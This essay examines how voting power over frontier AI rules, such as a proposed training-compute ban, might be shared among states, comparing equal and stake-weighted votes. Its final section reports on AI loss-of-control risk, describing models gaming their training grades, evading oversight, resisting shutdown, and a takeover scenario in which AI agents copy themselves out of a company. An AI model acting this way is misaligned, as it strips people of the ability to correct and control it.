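# How much say states should have over frontier AI rules when AI harms fall unevenly

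## Who gets a say in rules for advanced AI, and how much

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Frontier AI rules are the limits and duties that governments place, or propose to place, on the developers of these systems. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains one of the strictest proposals, a draft treaty that would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps computers perform to train a model. The drafters work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose leaders argue that superintelligence, AI far better than people at every mental task, would wipe out humanity if anyone built it with present methods.

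The ban would affect the United States and the Philippines very differently. Several of the leading AI companies are American, and Scher and colleagues concede that their treaty gives up the American lead in AI and would cost industry and financial markets money. The Philippines has no frontier developer, so it has no lead to give up. More capable AI might take over call centre work in its large outsourcing industry, and the drafters count mass unemployment among the dangers that a halt would reduce. But Filipinos would also forgo whatever benefits stronger systems might have brought. If the drafters are right about superintelligence, people in both countries face death without the ban.

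Here, a person's or state's stake is how much better or worse off they would be under one option than under another. The two countries have different stakes in the same rule. Should they have the same formal say over it (equal voice), or should a country's say rise with its stake (proportional voice)?

### What the rules contain and who drafts them

The compute limit in a training ban does much to determine whom the ban affects. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit that Scher and colleagues chose. Some other proposals would allow far more compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, covers eight proposals, four of which give a number for the hard limit, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the top of that range, the ban would bind only the largest developers, and most states would have no developers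 to restrain.

Most governments are considering gentler rules. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (British Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out four "guardrails" for an international agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve science and medicine and be kept from bad actors.

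Small groups of states write some rules for advanced AI, and forums open to all states produce others. The Danish newspaper B.T. reported in *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026) that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced his plan for common AI standards at the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, but means to negotiate them in the G20. The G20 consists of 19 countries, including the United States but not the Philippines, along with the European Union and the African Union. Members can also use their position in the group to oppose rules. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, reported that Washington would press the other members not to set up new AI oversight bodies. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a common pattern in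 which a few like-minded states launch an initiative and admit others later. By 2024, nine non-members had signed up to the AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. States that sign a finished text have much less say than those that write it, which helps to explain why the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, joined China in 2023 in calling for "full and equal participation of all States" in the UN's own talks on digital technology.

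### Being heard, holding a seat, casting a vote, holding a veto

"Having a say" can mean being heard, holding a seat, having a vote or holding a veto, and a state may have some of these without the others. A state that is only heard may speak and submit evidence, but others decide. A seat lets a state attend regularly without waiting for an invitation, though some seats carry no vote. A vote counts towards the result. A veto lets its holder stop a decision however everyone else votes.

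The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues includes all of these but distributes them very unevenly. Its Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. The council sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints the head of a technical body that runs the inspections. Every new council decision needs consensus, so either member could block it. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions on its own, including any lasting change to the training limit. Other parties may join the council's debates and see sensitive information only if the council picks them, so the Philippines could take part only if the United States and China both agreed.

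The Philippines' duties would be less conditional. Anyone in Manila who wanted to train a model with more than 10²² operations, a hundredth of the banned level, would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Staying out of the treaty would not help much, because the parties would deny outsiders large clusters of AI chips and might impose sanctions.

Scher and colleagues defend this on practical grounds. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, no ban could work without them, and a small council can amend the rules quickly. They expect the council to grow, and its members would pay the regular budget. These reasons are about leverage, and a state's power to wreck a rule is a poor guide to how badly the rule, or the lack of one, would hurt its people. Still, the argument has some force even for someone who cares only about stakes, because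 a fair council that the two countries refuse to join would not protect Filipinos.

Which states a veto helps depends on what happens if they can't agree. Before a treaty exists, developers remain free to train what they like, so a veto favours the states that want to go ahead. Once a ban is in force, it stays in place unless members agree to change it, so a veto favours whichever member is more afraid of AI.

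*The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray 2024) also includes weaker kinds of influence, such as protest, representation by a union and a "passive" kind, in which decision makers must review how their choices affect outsiders even if the outsiders take no part in the decision. For example, the council could be required to publish a study of how a change in the training limit would affect employment in the Philippines. This would demand little of the council, which could still make the change whatever the study found.

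### The all-affected principle

The usual reason for thinking the Philippines is owed a say is the all-affected principle, the view that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. The principle descends from a maxim of Roman private law, which Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, gives as "what touches all must be approved by all". Fung and Gray quote a fuller Latin version that covers what touches all *similarly*. The word "similarly", missing from Warren's version, matters here because AI rules affect people in such different ways.

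The modern version of this principle owes much to the American political scientist Robert Dahl. In 1970, Dahl thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he immediately worried about where it led. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his people should be allowed to vote in American elections because American politics had such profound consequences for his country. Dahl thought there might be some wisdom in the remark. The argument is stronger for frontier AI rules. If Congress lifts a limit on training, and the treaty's drafters are right about the danger, a voter in Lima has as much to lose as a voter in Ohio.

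In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin took the principle to its limit. If the vote goes to the people whom a decision actually affects, then who can vote depends on which option wins, which in turn depends on who votes. Passing the training ban would affect developers and chip makers, while rejecting it would affect everyone who has to live with the next generation of models, so nobody could list the eligible voters until the votes were counted. The way to avoid this circularity is to include everyone whom any possible result might affect. But the possible results depend on what is on the agenda, and keeping an item off the agenda affects people too. The vote therefore has to go to anyone whom any decision on any possible agenda might affect, which means that practically everybody would vote on practically everything.

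Goodin accepted the conclusion, but others have taken it as a sign of an earlier mistake. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle then cannot serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries around groups of voters. Warren replies that the absurdity arises only if every effect, however slight, earns an equal vote. Warren would base claims to a say on people's essential interests, those that bear on developing and governing their own lives, and would meet many of these claims by means other than voting, such as legal standing or representation by advocacy groups.

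*Defining the demos* proposes instead leaving the decision with the group that now makes it and limiting what that group may do to others. Under this proposal, Americans would keep making American AI policy, provided they did not injure Filipinos. This works well enough for harms that everyone can recognise. But the harm at issue in a training ban is a risk of disputed size, and somebody has to decide how large a risk counts as an injury. The limit protects outsiders very little if Americans decide that alone, and letting outsiders help decide raises again the question of who should have how much say.

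For most subjects, Goodin's result looks like a reason to give up on the principle, since it would mean a world vote even on parking in Fridley, Minnesota. The result is much less strange for a rule that bears on human extinction, because such a rule affects everyone. The remaining question is how much say each person should get.

### Who is included and how much say each gets

Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, point out that the right to a say in decisions that affect one's life is compatible with many ways of weighting that say. In their example, three people vote on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person and hardly at all to the other two, who are mildly against it. With equal votes, each proposal fails by two to one, and each person loses the one decision that mattered to them. If votes rise with stakes,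 so that the person with most at stake holds more than half the weight, all three proposals pass. Both systems satisfy the all-affected principle because the same people take part in the same votes, but they produce opposite results.

The example is an easy case because everyone knows the stakes and they are very unequal. States bargaining over AI would have a strong incentive to exaggerate their own stakes.

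Dahl asked whether people who pay more tax should have more say, if being affected is what entitles people to a say. Philosophers have since disagreed about this. Tännsjö observes in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy* that some hold that everyone affected should have an equal chance to take part, whatever their stakes, while others hold that influence should be proportional to stakes. Both groups can appeal to the equal worth of persons, the first as a reason to count each person once and the second as a reason to give the same loss the same weight, whoever suffers it.

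### Equal states or equal persons

"Equal" is also ambiguous when the voters are countries, because it can apply to states or to people. International law starts from sovereign equality, the principle that all states have equal standing, and the UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. (The Security Council is an exception, since its five permanent members hold vetoes.) India has more than 1.4 billion people and Tuvalu, in the Pacific, has about 10,000, so in the General Assembly each Tuvaluan has roughly 140,000 times the voting weight of each Indian. Giving each person an equal voice would mean weighting votes by population. India would then have about 140,000 votes for each one of Tuvalu's, and Tuvalu would have almost no influence on the outcome.

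The all-affected principle was made for individuals. Angell and Huseby state it in terms of what "a person" should have, and Warren holds that individuals are the moral units of a democracy and that states matter for what they provide to individuals. Giving the Philippines a vote is then, at best, a stand-in for giving Filipinos votes. It may be a poor one, since a call centre worker in Cebu and the owner of a Manila firm that sells AI tools want different things from a limit on AI training, and their government casts a single vote for both. Still, there are reasons to give states a vote, since governments sign treaties and send inspectors, and a small people has reason to want protection from larger ones that a headcount would never give it.

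Proportional voice has the same ambiguity. Suppose a rule would cost every Tuvaluan half a year's income and every Indian one per cent of a year's income. India's total loss would be far larger, at 14 million years of local income against Tuvalu's 5,000, but Tuvalu's loss per head would be fifty times India's. Anyone who proposes to give votes to "the states with most to lose" has to choose between total and per-head losses, which can favour opposite states.

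Equal and proportional voice differ most in practice when a harm falls very unevenly. Loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop advanced AI systems, would affect almost everyone. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute believes AI could outrun human oversight on the current course, though it considers this "highly uncertain". Job losses would fall hardest on countries that sell office and call centre work abroad, such as India and the Philippines. Data extraction, in which foreign companies collect people's data or buy their labour cheaply to prepare it, takes much of what makes AI valuable from poorer states, while most of the profit goes elsewhere. Military use of AI most endangers people who live where the fighting happens, often far from the states that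 build the systems.

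## How stakes can be turned into votes

Proportional voice needs a rule for converting people's stakes into numbers of votes. The best-known one comes from the philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who hold in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) that "power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes". For them, stakes include everything that makes a life go better or worse, not only money. Strong feelings alone do not count. Someone who detests AI, but whose life would go equally well with or without a training ban, has no stake in the ban and so gets no votes on it.

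Equal votes are then a special case, suited to groups whose members have about the same amount to gain or lose. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think this is usually true of national elections. Their principle also explains why towns set their own parking rules and people choose their own religion, because outsiders have little or no stake in those decisions. By the same reasoning, they favour some kind of world government for decisions that have consequences all over the world.

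Defenders of weighting votes by stakes appeal to equal respect, autonomy and better outcomes. Respect is also the usual argument for one person, one vote, and it works well when stakes are equal. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes let people the decision barely affects overrule people whose lives depend on it, which seems disrespectful to those with more at stake. Critics answer that unequal votes sort citizens into higher and lower ranks. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, replies that this objection fails if the unequal votes are justified in a way that treats people as equals. The reply is convincing for weights that change with each decision, since someone with ten votes today may have one tomorrow. It is weaker if the same people, or the same states, get more votes every time.

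Respect does not justify giving people extra votes for their knowledge. The Victorian philosopher John Stuart Mill wanted to give educated people several votes each, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject this scheme because expertise does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests. Experts may still persuade voters in debate. By this reasoning, the United States' knowledge of frontier AI would entitle it to a careful hearing but not to extra votes.

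Autonomy, or control over one's own life, is greatest when people decide alone on matters that concern only them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that shared decisions come closest to this when people with more at stake have more power. If everyone had an equal vote on everything, people would have equal but little control over their own lives, because everyone else would have just as much say over them.

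### Why the weighted majority picks the larger total

The argument from better outcomes rests on a theorem, which a world of three people is enough to illustrate. Ana works in a call centre in Cebu and would lose her job to better models. Ben works for a large AI company that can easily afford a licence. Carla owns a small AI company that can't. She would like no rules at all, but she prefers a training ban, which stops everybody, to licences, which stop only her. Suppose these points measure how well each life would go:

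| | Training ban | Licences | No rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| Carla | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 7 |

If Ana, Ben and Carla each have one vote in a choice between a ban and no rules, no rules wins two to one. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give each voter a weight equal to how much the choice affects that voter. Ana then casts 9 votes for the ban, and Ben and Carla cast 3 each against it. The ban wins 9 to 6, and it also has the higher total, 10 against 7.

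The two results always agree. If u(x) is how well a person's life goes under option x, anyone who prefers x to y casts u(x) − u(y) votes for x, and anyone who prefers y casts u(y) − u(x) votes for y. So x wins when its supporters' gains add up to more than its opponents' losses. This happens exactly when u(x) − u(y), summed over everybody, is above zero, which means the total for x is greater than the total for y. The margin in votes equals the gap between the totals, which is 3 in the example.

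Equal votes also produce a cycle among these three people's choices. Having no rules beats the ban, the ban beats licences (Ana and Carla prefer it), and licences beat having no rules (Ana and Ben prefer them). Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the outcome. Weighted majorities can't produce a cycle, because the winner of each vote has a higher total than the option it beats.

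This works only if the weights change with each pair of options. Between licences and no rules, Ana has 1 vote, Ben 2 and Carla 4, so having no rules wins 4 to 3, which matches the totals. If each person instead had one fixed weight, equal to the gap between their best and worst options, Ana would have 9 votes, Ben 5 and Carla 4. Licences would then beat no rules 14 to 4, although licences have the lowest total of all. A single weight can't reflect that Ana cares a great deal about getting a ban and very little about which of the other two she gets.

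Setting weights separately for each pair of options gives a lot of power to whoever chooses the pair. If the ban never reaches the ballot, Ana's weight drops from 9 to 1. Angell considers an extreme case in which both large parties ignore a minority, whose members therefore seem to have no stake in which of them wins. One answer is that the minority regains a stake if a small party that cares about them is on the ballot. Another is to measure stakes against all possible options, or against what people are morally entitled to, instead of against the status quo. That protects people like Ana from a rigged agenda, but it reintroduces the error that fixed weights cause.

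Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that officials who know everybody's stakes should still hold a vote rather than just add up the stakes, because a stake measures how much a choice matters to someone, but not which option is better for them. Officials may know that a limit on AI training matters greatly to call centre workers, but they need the vote to learn whether the workers would rather protect their jobs or have the benefits of stronger AI.

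Weighting votes by stakes works as the theorem says only if people vote for what is in fact better for them. Angell and Huseby object that giving extra votes to badly off people who misjudge their interests could leave them even worse off. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hope that public debate will correct mistakes about facts. Debate may not help much when the question is the risk of losing control of AI, since well-informed people still disagree about how likely that is.

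### How exact the numbers have to be

Real estimates of stakes will be rougher than Ana's table, so it matters how much harm their errors do. *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates* (Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang, 2023) starts with a housing referendum. A tenth of the residents are renters who may lose their homes and would each gain 100 points from new building. The rest are homeowners who would each lose 1 point. With equal votes the homeowners win easily, although new building would do about eleven times as much good as harm. The lost benefit grows without limit as the renters' stakes rise.

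Even crude weights limit how bad the result can be. If officials overestimate some people's stakes by up to a factor of two relative to others', the result can be at most twice as bad as with correct weights. Suppose Ana's points were double what they should be. The ban would still beat no rules in the vote, but its true total would be 5.5 against 7, so about a fifth of the achievable good would be lost. The guarantee is weaker when a ballot has several options. If the option with the most weighted first choices wins, the best of three options can be up to three times as good as the winner, even when the weights are right. Flanigan and colleagues also proved that stake weights do not improve the worst case for most popular methods based on full rankings.

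These results assume that all stakes can be measured on one scale. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a paper on authorisation and coordination, points out that money is a poor measure of dignity, rights or irreversible harm, and that people may misreport what they stand to lose. It recommends checking whether the result holds on other reasonable scales and, where stakes can't be compared, keeping separate classes of affected people instead of combining all stakes into one number. Rules for frontier AI would need such checks because some people would be weighing lost wages and others a risk of death.

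### A share of each decision or a fixed budget

Angell and Huseby turn the principle into a formula for each separate decision:

weight = own stake ÷ sum of everyone's stakes

Suppose each person in their example of three people and three proposals has a stake of 10 in a different proposal and 1 in each of the other two. On every proposal, the person most affected then has 10/12 of the weight, or 83 per cent, and the other two have about 8 per cent each. Nothing that happens in one decision changes anyone's weight in the next.

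*Double Voting* (Goodin and Tanasoca, 2014) asks why dual citizens may vote in two countries when nobody may vote twice in one election. Goodin had accepted a world vote on practically everything, but here he and Tanasoca argue for a different kind of equality, in which everyone has equal power over the world through voting. Each person would get the same total voting power and divide it among the decisions that affect them, so that the fractions add up to one. In the example above, this gives exactly the same weights, because everyone's stakes add up to 12.

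The two rules give different results when some people have more at stake overall. Suppose Dina has a stake of 10 in each of three AI decisions, on jobs, data and weapons, while Emil has a stake of 4 in the jobs decision and none in the others. Angell and Huseby would give Dina 71 per cent of the weight in the jobs decision. With equal budgets, Dina would split her vote equally among the three decisions, while Emil would put his whole vote on jobs and outweigh her there three to one. States that AI affects in many ways would be in Dina's position.

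A fixed budget of votes discourages exaggeration. Under Angell and Huseby's formula, a state gains votes by inflating its stake, whereas a state with a fixed budget that treats every issue as vital only spreads its votes thinly. Flanigan and colleagues analysed a version in which the weight a voter puts on an issue uses up the square of that weight from the budget. Someone who cares about two issues in the ratio of four to three would choose weights of 0.8 and 0.6, which use up 0.64 and 0.36 of a budget of 1. Voters thus reveal their relative stakes through the weights they choose, provided they vote honestly and think their chance of swinging a result rises in proportion to their weight.

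Their proof also shows that votes match stakes across people only if everyone's total stakes are similar, and that the possible loss grows in proportion to the gap between the highest and lowest totals. They suggest choosing issues that balance these totals, for example by putting bus services, which matter to people without cars, on the same ballot as potholes, which matter to drivers. But drivers who live beside the proposed bus stops have a lot at stake in both, which upsets the balance. A package of AI rules would have to balance total stakes across nearly 200 states.

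Angell and Huseby also object to the budget on principle. In their example, Albert votes in France and Brita votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and acquires the same interest in Australian border rules. Because France is the more powerful country, Albert already has more power over the world, so his vote in Australia would have to count for less than Brita's. Angell and Huseby call this "resource fetishism", meaning that it equalises votes regardless of what the votes do for people's lives. They add that votes on different issues are not a scarce good, because Albert's say in a decision that doesn't affect Brita takes nothing from her. This is true of Albert and Brita, but when rules affect nearly everybody, each additional vote dilutes all the others.

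Angell and Huseby concede that a budget would be easier to run than a register of everyone's stakes. *Proportionality in its place* (Tanasoca 2025) examines a way to avoid both. Before voting, voters would weigh each person's claim by how much the decision affects that person. No official would have to measure anything, but the result would depend on how fairly voters treat other people's claims. Governments that send delegates to defend the national interest are unlikely to treat those claims fairly.

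### From persons to states

Two things change when the voters are states. One delegate speaks for millions of people who disagree with each other, and a treaty usually fixes the weights long before anyone knows what the members will vote on. Barberà and Jackson (2006), in *On the Weights of Nations*, looked for the weights that would do the most good under these conditions. In their model, each country's delegate votes either for a change or for the status quo, and the best voting rule is the one with the highest expected total well-being, summed over all the people in all the countries. If u stands for how much better off a person would be with the change (a negative number if worse off), then

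weight of a country = expected sum of u over its people, given that its delegate votes for the change

If 62 per cent of a country's people favour a proposal and 38 per cent oppose it, all equally strongly, the surplus in favour is 24 per cent of the population. The country's weight is the average surplus to expect when its delegate votes yes.

Other things being equal, a country whose people have twice as much at stake gets twice the weight, which is proportional voice for states. In *Optimal Apportionment*, Koriyama, Laslier and colleagues (2012) describe the basic message as weighting countries by how important an issue is to them, and point out that the founders of an institution can't know this in advance. The formula also gives less weight to countries with unresponsive governments. If a dictator's votes are unrelated to what the population wants, they carry no information about the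 people's interests, so the country's weight falls to zero however large it is.

For simplicity, the formula gives a country's vote the same weight whether it is a yes or a no. But a country that typically loses more from unwelcome changes than it gains from welcome ones should have more weight when it votes no. If the ratio of losses to gains is the same for every country, raising the threshold for change has the same effect. When losses are twice as large as gains, the right threshold is two thirds of the total weight.

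Barberà and Jackson's smallest example has two countries with one inhabitant each and a third with three. Each person is equally likely to favour either option, independently of everyone else, and gains 1 if their side wins and loses 1 if it doesn't. Votes in proportion to population would be 1, 1 and 3, which would let the third country decide everything. But its three inhabitants all agree only a quarter of the time. Otherwise they split two to one, and the majority's surplus over the minority is one person. The expected surplus is therefore ¼ × 3 + ¾ × 1 = 1.5, and the best weights are 1, 1 and 1.5.

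With those weights, any two countries can outvote the third. Each country gets its way three quarters of the time, which is worth an average of 0.5 to each small country and 0.75 to the large one, for a total of 1.75. Under population weights, the large country gains 1.5 on average and the small ones break even, for a total of 1.5. In this example, equal votes therefore serve people better overall than votes in proportion to population.

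A member's voting weight is the number of votes it casts, and its voting power is its chance of changing the result. The third country in this example has 50% more votes than each of the others but no more power, because all three are equally able to change the result. Brighouse and Fleurbaey mention a voter with one vote who faces three voters with two votes each. A majority takes four of the seven votes, which any two of the larger voters already have, so the single vote never matters. They conclude that stakes should determine voting weight rather than voting power, because the theorem is about weights. A lack of power is harmless if the weights change with every decision, since a voter with no power in one decision may have a great deal in the next. But if a treaty fixes the weights for decades, a state may have no power for that whole time.

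The best weights can leave some countries unable to change any outcome. If the third country's population rises from three to seven, its weight becomes about 2.19, more than the other two combined, so it decides every vote alone. *Having enough of a say* (Bengtson and Nielsen, 2025) discusses the view that everyone should have enough of a say, whether or not the shares are equal. These weights fail that standard, since any definition of "enough" worth having would rule out a say that can never change anything.

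For larger countries, the result depends on how opinion divides within them. Barberà and Jackson imagine that each country consists of equal blocks, such as farmers or union members. People within a block always agree, while different blocks form their views independently. If every country has the same number of blocks, a large country's blocks are bigger, and weights should be proportional to population. If all blocks are the same size, a large country has more of them, and more of its disagreements cancel out. Among 100 independent voters, the average surplus of the majority over the minority is about 8 people, while among 10,000 it is about 80. A hundred times as many voters produce only ten times the surplus, so weights should rise roughly with the square root of population. India would then have about 374 votes for each of Tuvalu's, compared with 140,000 under proportional weights.

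Lionel Penrose proposed the square-root rule in 1946, when governments were discussing the voting system of the United Nations, according to *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015). He wanted to give every person, in whatever country, the same influence on the result, rather than to maximize total well-being. Kurz and colleagues kept his aim but studied choices along a scale, such as a tax rate, where Penrose had considered only yes or no. The level of a training limit is also a choice along a scale. Like Penrose, they found that a country's voting weight should be proportional to the square root of its population if all voters' opinions are independent. Once opinion divides strongly along national lines, they found that the weight should be proportional to the population itself.

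European governments have used both patterns. Weights in the EU's Nice Treaty of 2000 rose much more slowly than population, and Barberà and Jackson found that they closely match those for equal blocks of a million people. The draft constitution of 2003 proposed weights proportional to population. Koriyama and colleagues think the square-root rule is fragile, because even a slight tendency for compatriots to agree makes a country's surplus grow in line with its population. They still favour giving small countries more than their population share. Under population weights, a country with most of the people wins every vote, while the small ones win half the time by luck. Some weight should therefore move to the small countries if each additional win matters less to those who already win often.

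The right voting weights for frontier AI depend on the rule. If a rule would destroy or save a whole national industry, most people in that country may want the same thing, so the country's weight should be close to its share of the population. If people in every country are split over a rule in much the same way, weights proportional to the square root of population fit better.

All of Barberà and Jackson's weights depend on the assumption that preferences in one country are independent of preferences in another. Without it, a vote from Manila is also evidence of what people in Jakarta want, and the best rule becomes a complicated function of the whole pattern of votes rather than a fixed set of weights. Kirsch and Toth (2021), in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, looked for weights that keep the council's result close to that of a referendum of everyone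 when voters influence one another. If the influence is weak, each country should get the same basic number of votes plus a number that rises with the square root of its population. If it is strong and pulls all countries the same way, they nearly always agree, so any weights are as good as any others. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) contains a similar result for voters who influence each other across borders. Kirsch and Toth also found that if the countries form two opposing camps, the difference between the camps' total weights matters, but the division within each camp doesn't. If the world split into an American and a Chinese camp over AI, how many votes India and Tuvalu each had would matter much less than which camp each joined.

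### When the rich have more to lose

If votes rise with stakes, people who own data centres and AI shares would seem to deserve many votes. Goodin and Tanasoca raise this objection to proportional votes, which they think contradict the equality central to democracy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey recall that the old rules denying the vote to people without property relied partly on a similar idea, that politics concerned only those who paid taxes.

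They reply that money is the wrong measure. A million dollars changes a billionaire's life very little, so the billionaire's stake in it is small. They also allow for priority to the worse off. Before calculating the weights, they convert each person's well-being with a formula that makes gains count for more when the person is worse off. If the formula takes square roots, a rise from 1 to 4 counts as 1, while a rise from 81 to 84 counts as about 0.17. The proof still works, but the weighted majority now picks the option with the greater total of converted well-being.

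Angell and Huseby reply to the complaint without converting anyone's well-being. Poor people have interests that do not depend on property, such as a home or a traditional way of life, and many of them may be on the other side of a decision. Autonomy also matters more to people who have little of it, so a small group about to lose a place their way of life depends on may together have a greater stake than an investor with a fortune in the project. Angell and Huseby accept that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people. Selling votes would make the problem worse because, as Flanigan and colleagues point out, poorer people buy fewer votes when each dollar matters more to them, so the count understates their stakes.

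How stakes are measured can change which state gets more votes. Suppose an AI rule would cost every American $1,000 out of an income of $80,000, and every Filipino $200 out of $4,000. There are about 340 million Americans and 115 million Filipinos, so if votes were allocated by total dollars lost, the United States would get about fifteen times as many as the Philippines. But the Americans would lose 1.25 per cent of their income and the Filipinos 5 per cent. If votes were allocated by the share of income lost, multiplied by population, the Philippines would get about four votes for every three American ones. Giving extra weight to the losses of worse-off people would widen the Philippines' lead.

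Angell and Huseby still reject priority weights. They read Brighouse and Fleurbaey as measuring a stake by how far someone falls short of what justice requires, which would give two equally well-off people equal votes even if a decision affected one hugely and the other barely. The theorem doesn't imply this, because its weights also depend on how much the decision changes each person's life. Their other objection is harder to answer. People disagree about how much priority the poor should have, and setting the weights settles that question before anyone votes on it. Their own reply about autonomy has a similar problem, because it also gives priority to those who have less. Among states, the disagreement would follow national income quite closely. The United States and the Philippines would have to use some other rule to agree on the measure before they could weight votes by stakes.

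## Loss of control of AI, a danger that nearly every state shares

Stakes should be easiest to compare for loss of control, which could kill people in every country. States that can't agree on how to measure lost income may still agree that dying is about as bad for an American as for a Filipino. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is a survey of the evidence on AI risks, with contributions from more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on emergency response, adopts the report's definition, which covers cases where nobody controls a general-purpose AI system (or several of them) any longer, and people can regain control only at extreme cost or not at all. This could lead to extinction, or people might survive but permanently lose all influence over their future.

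### How people could lose control

Developers grade what a model does during training and adjust the model to earn higher grades. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported on lectures by Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, who fears that models are learning to game the grading instead of learning to help people. Such gaming does limited damage while people can check a model's work and correct it. People might lose that ability if models could evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist attempts to shut them down. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities Risks and Safeguards* names these three abilities as the ones that could lead to loss of control.

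Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarised a scenario that Paul Christiano considers plausible. A large group of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies, all more capable than people, take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet and then overthrow the American government.

Borders would do little to stop an AI that had escaped human control. A model is a set of files, and copies can cross a border as easily as an email. The Philippines could forbid all AI development at home, but its banks and phone networks would still be on the same internet. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes a lecture in which Paul Christiano warned that many people might die after an AI takeover if humanity could not keep its environment habitable. That danger would also cross borders, because all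 countries share one atmosphere.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also covers cases in which people lose control by deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, or as AI gradually gains economic, cultural and governmental influence. Borders might slow the gradual route. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, more than half of working-age people in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates use AI tools, compared with under a tenth in many poorer economies. A country that leaves few decisions to AI would keep control of its own institutions for longer, but it would still have to trade with countries that had handed most decisions to AI, and perhaps defend itself against them.

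### How likely it is

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that current AI systems did not pose an immediate risk of loss of control. They found too little evidence to tell whether current models' abilities and tendencies would develop into such a risk, and experts disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

Later assessments deal with particular models. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment (goals that conflict with what people intended) that the company has missed. Anthropic lists several ways this could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

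METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, responded in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards had made them safe. That reassurance is temporary, since developers are working to make models more capable. They also called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

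Paul Christiano is much more worried. He puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Over three years, his figure is close to 50% if AI companies fail to act (EconoTimes, 2026, *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%*). He also sees a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down, he said in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, but gave the interview as a private citizen.

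METR and Paul Christiano could both be right, because METR reviewed models that existed in July and Christiano is forecasting what stronger ones will do. But a government that wants to know how much its people have at stake in a training ban needs the forecast, and experts disagree most about that.

### Why equal stakes give votes by population

Suppose that loss of control would be equally likely to reach everyone and equally bad for each person it reached. Call each person's stake s. If a state's votes are proportional to the total stake of its people, then

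India's votes ÷ Tuvalu's votes = (1,400,000,000 × s) ÷ (10,000 × s) = 140,000

Because s cancels out, the ratio is the same whether the chance of catastrophe is one in two or one in a million. Governments that disagree completely about the risk could therefore still agree on how many votes each should have.

Equal stakes are therefore a reason to give people, but not states, equal votes. With one vote per state, Tuvalu has about half a per cent of the votes among the UN's 193 members, although its people are about one in 800,000 of those a global danger threatens.

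Defenders of one vote per state could reply that a catastrophe would also destroy Tuvalu's language, customs and self-government, and that the end of a people is a loss beyond the deaths. This would add a fixed amount to every state's stake. If that amount equalled the stakes of a million people, India would still have almost 1,400 times as many votes as Tuvalu. For Tuvalu to have even half as many votes as India, its end as a nation would have to be about as bad as the deaths of all 1.4 billion people in India, not counting the harm to individual Tuvaluans.

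The square-root rule may suit this danger, because the danger may well divide people in every country in much the same way. The rule would help Tuvalu, but India would still have hundreds of times as many votes.

Even individual people would not have exactly equal stakes. A 20-year-old has more years to lose than an 80-year-old, so the Philippines, with its young population, would get somewhat more votes per person than Japan. If people survived but AI ran the world, Americans would lose influence over world affairs that Tuvaluans never had. Adjustments like these might double or halve a country's weight, which is a small change compared with a ratio of 140,000.

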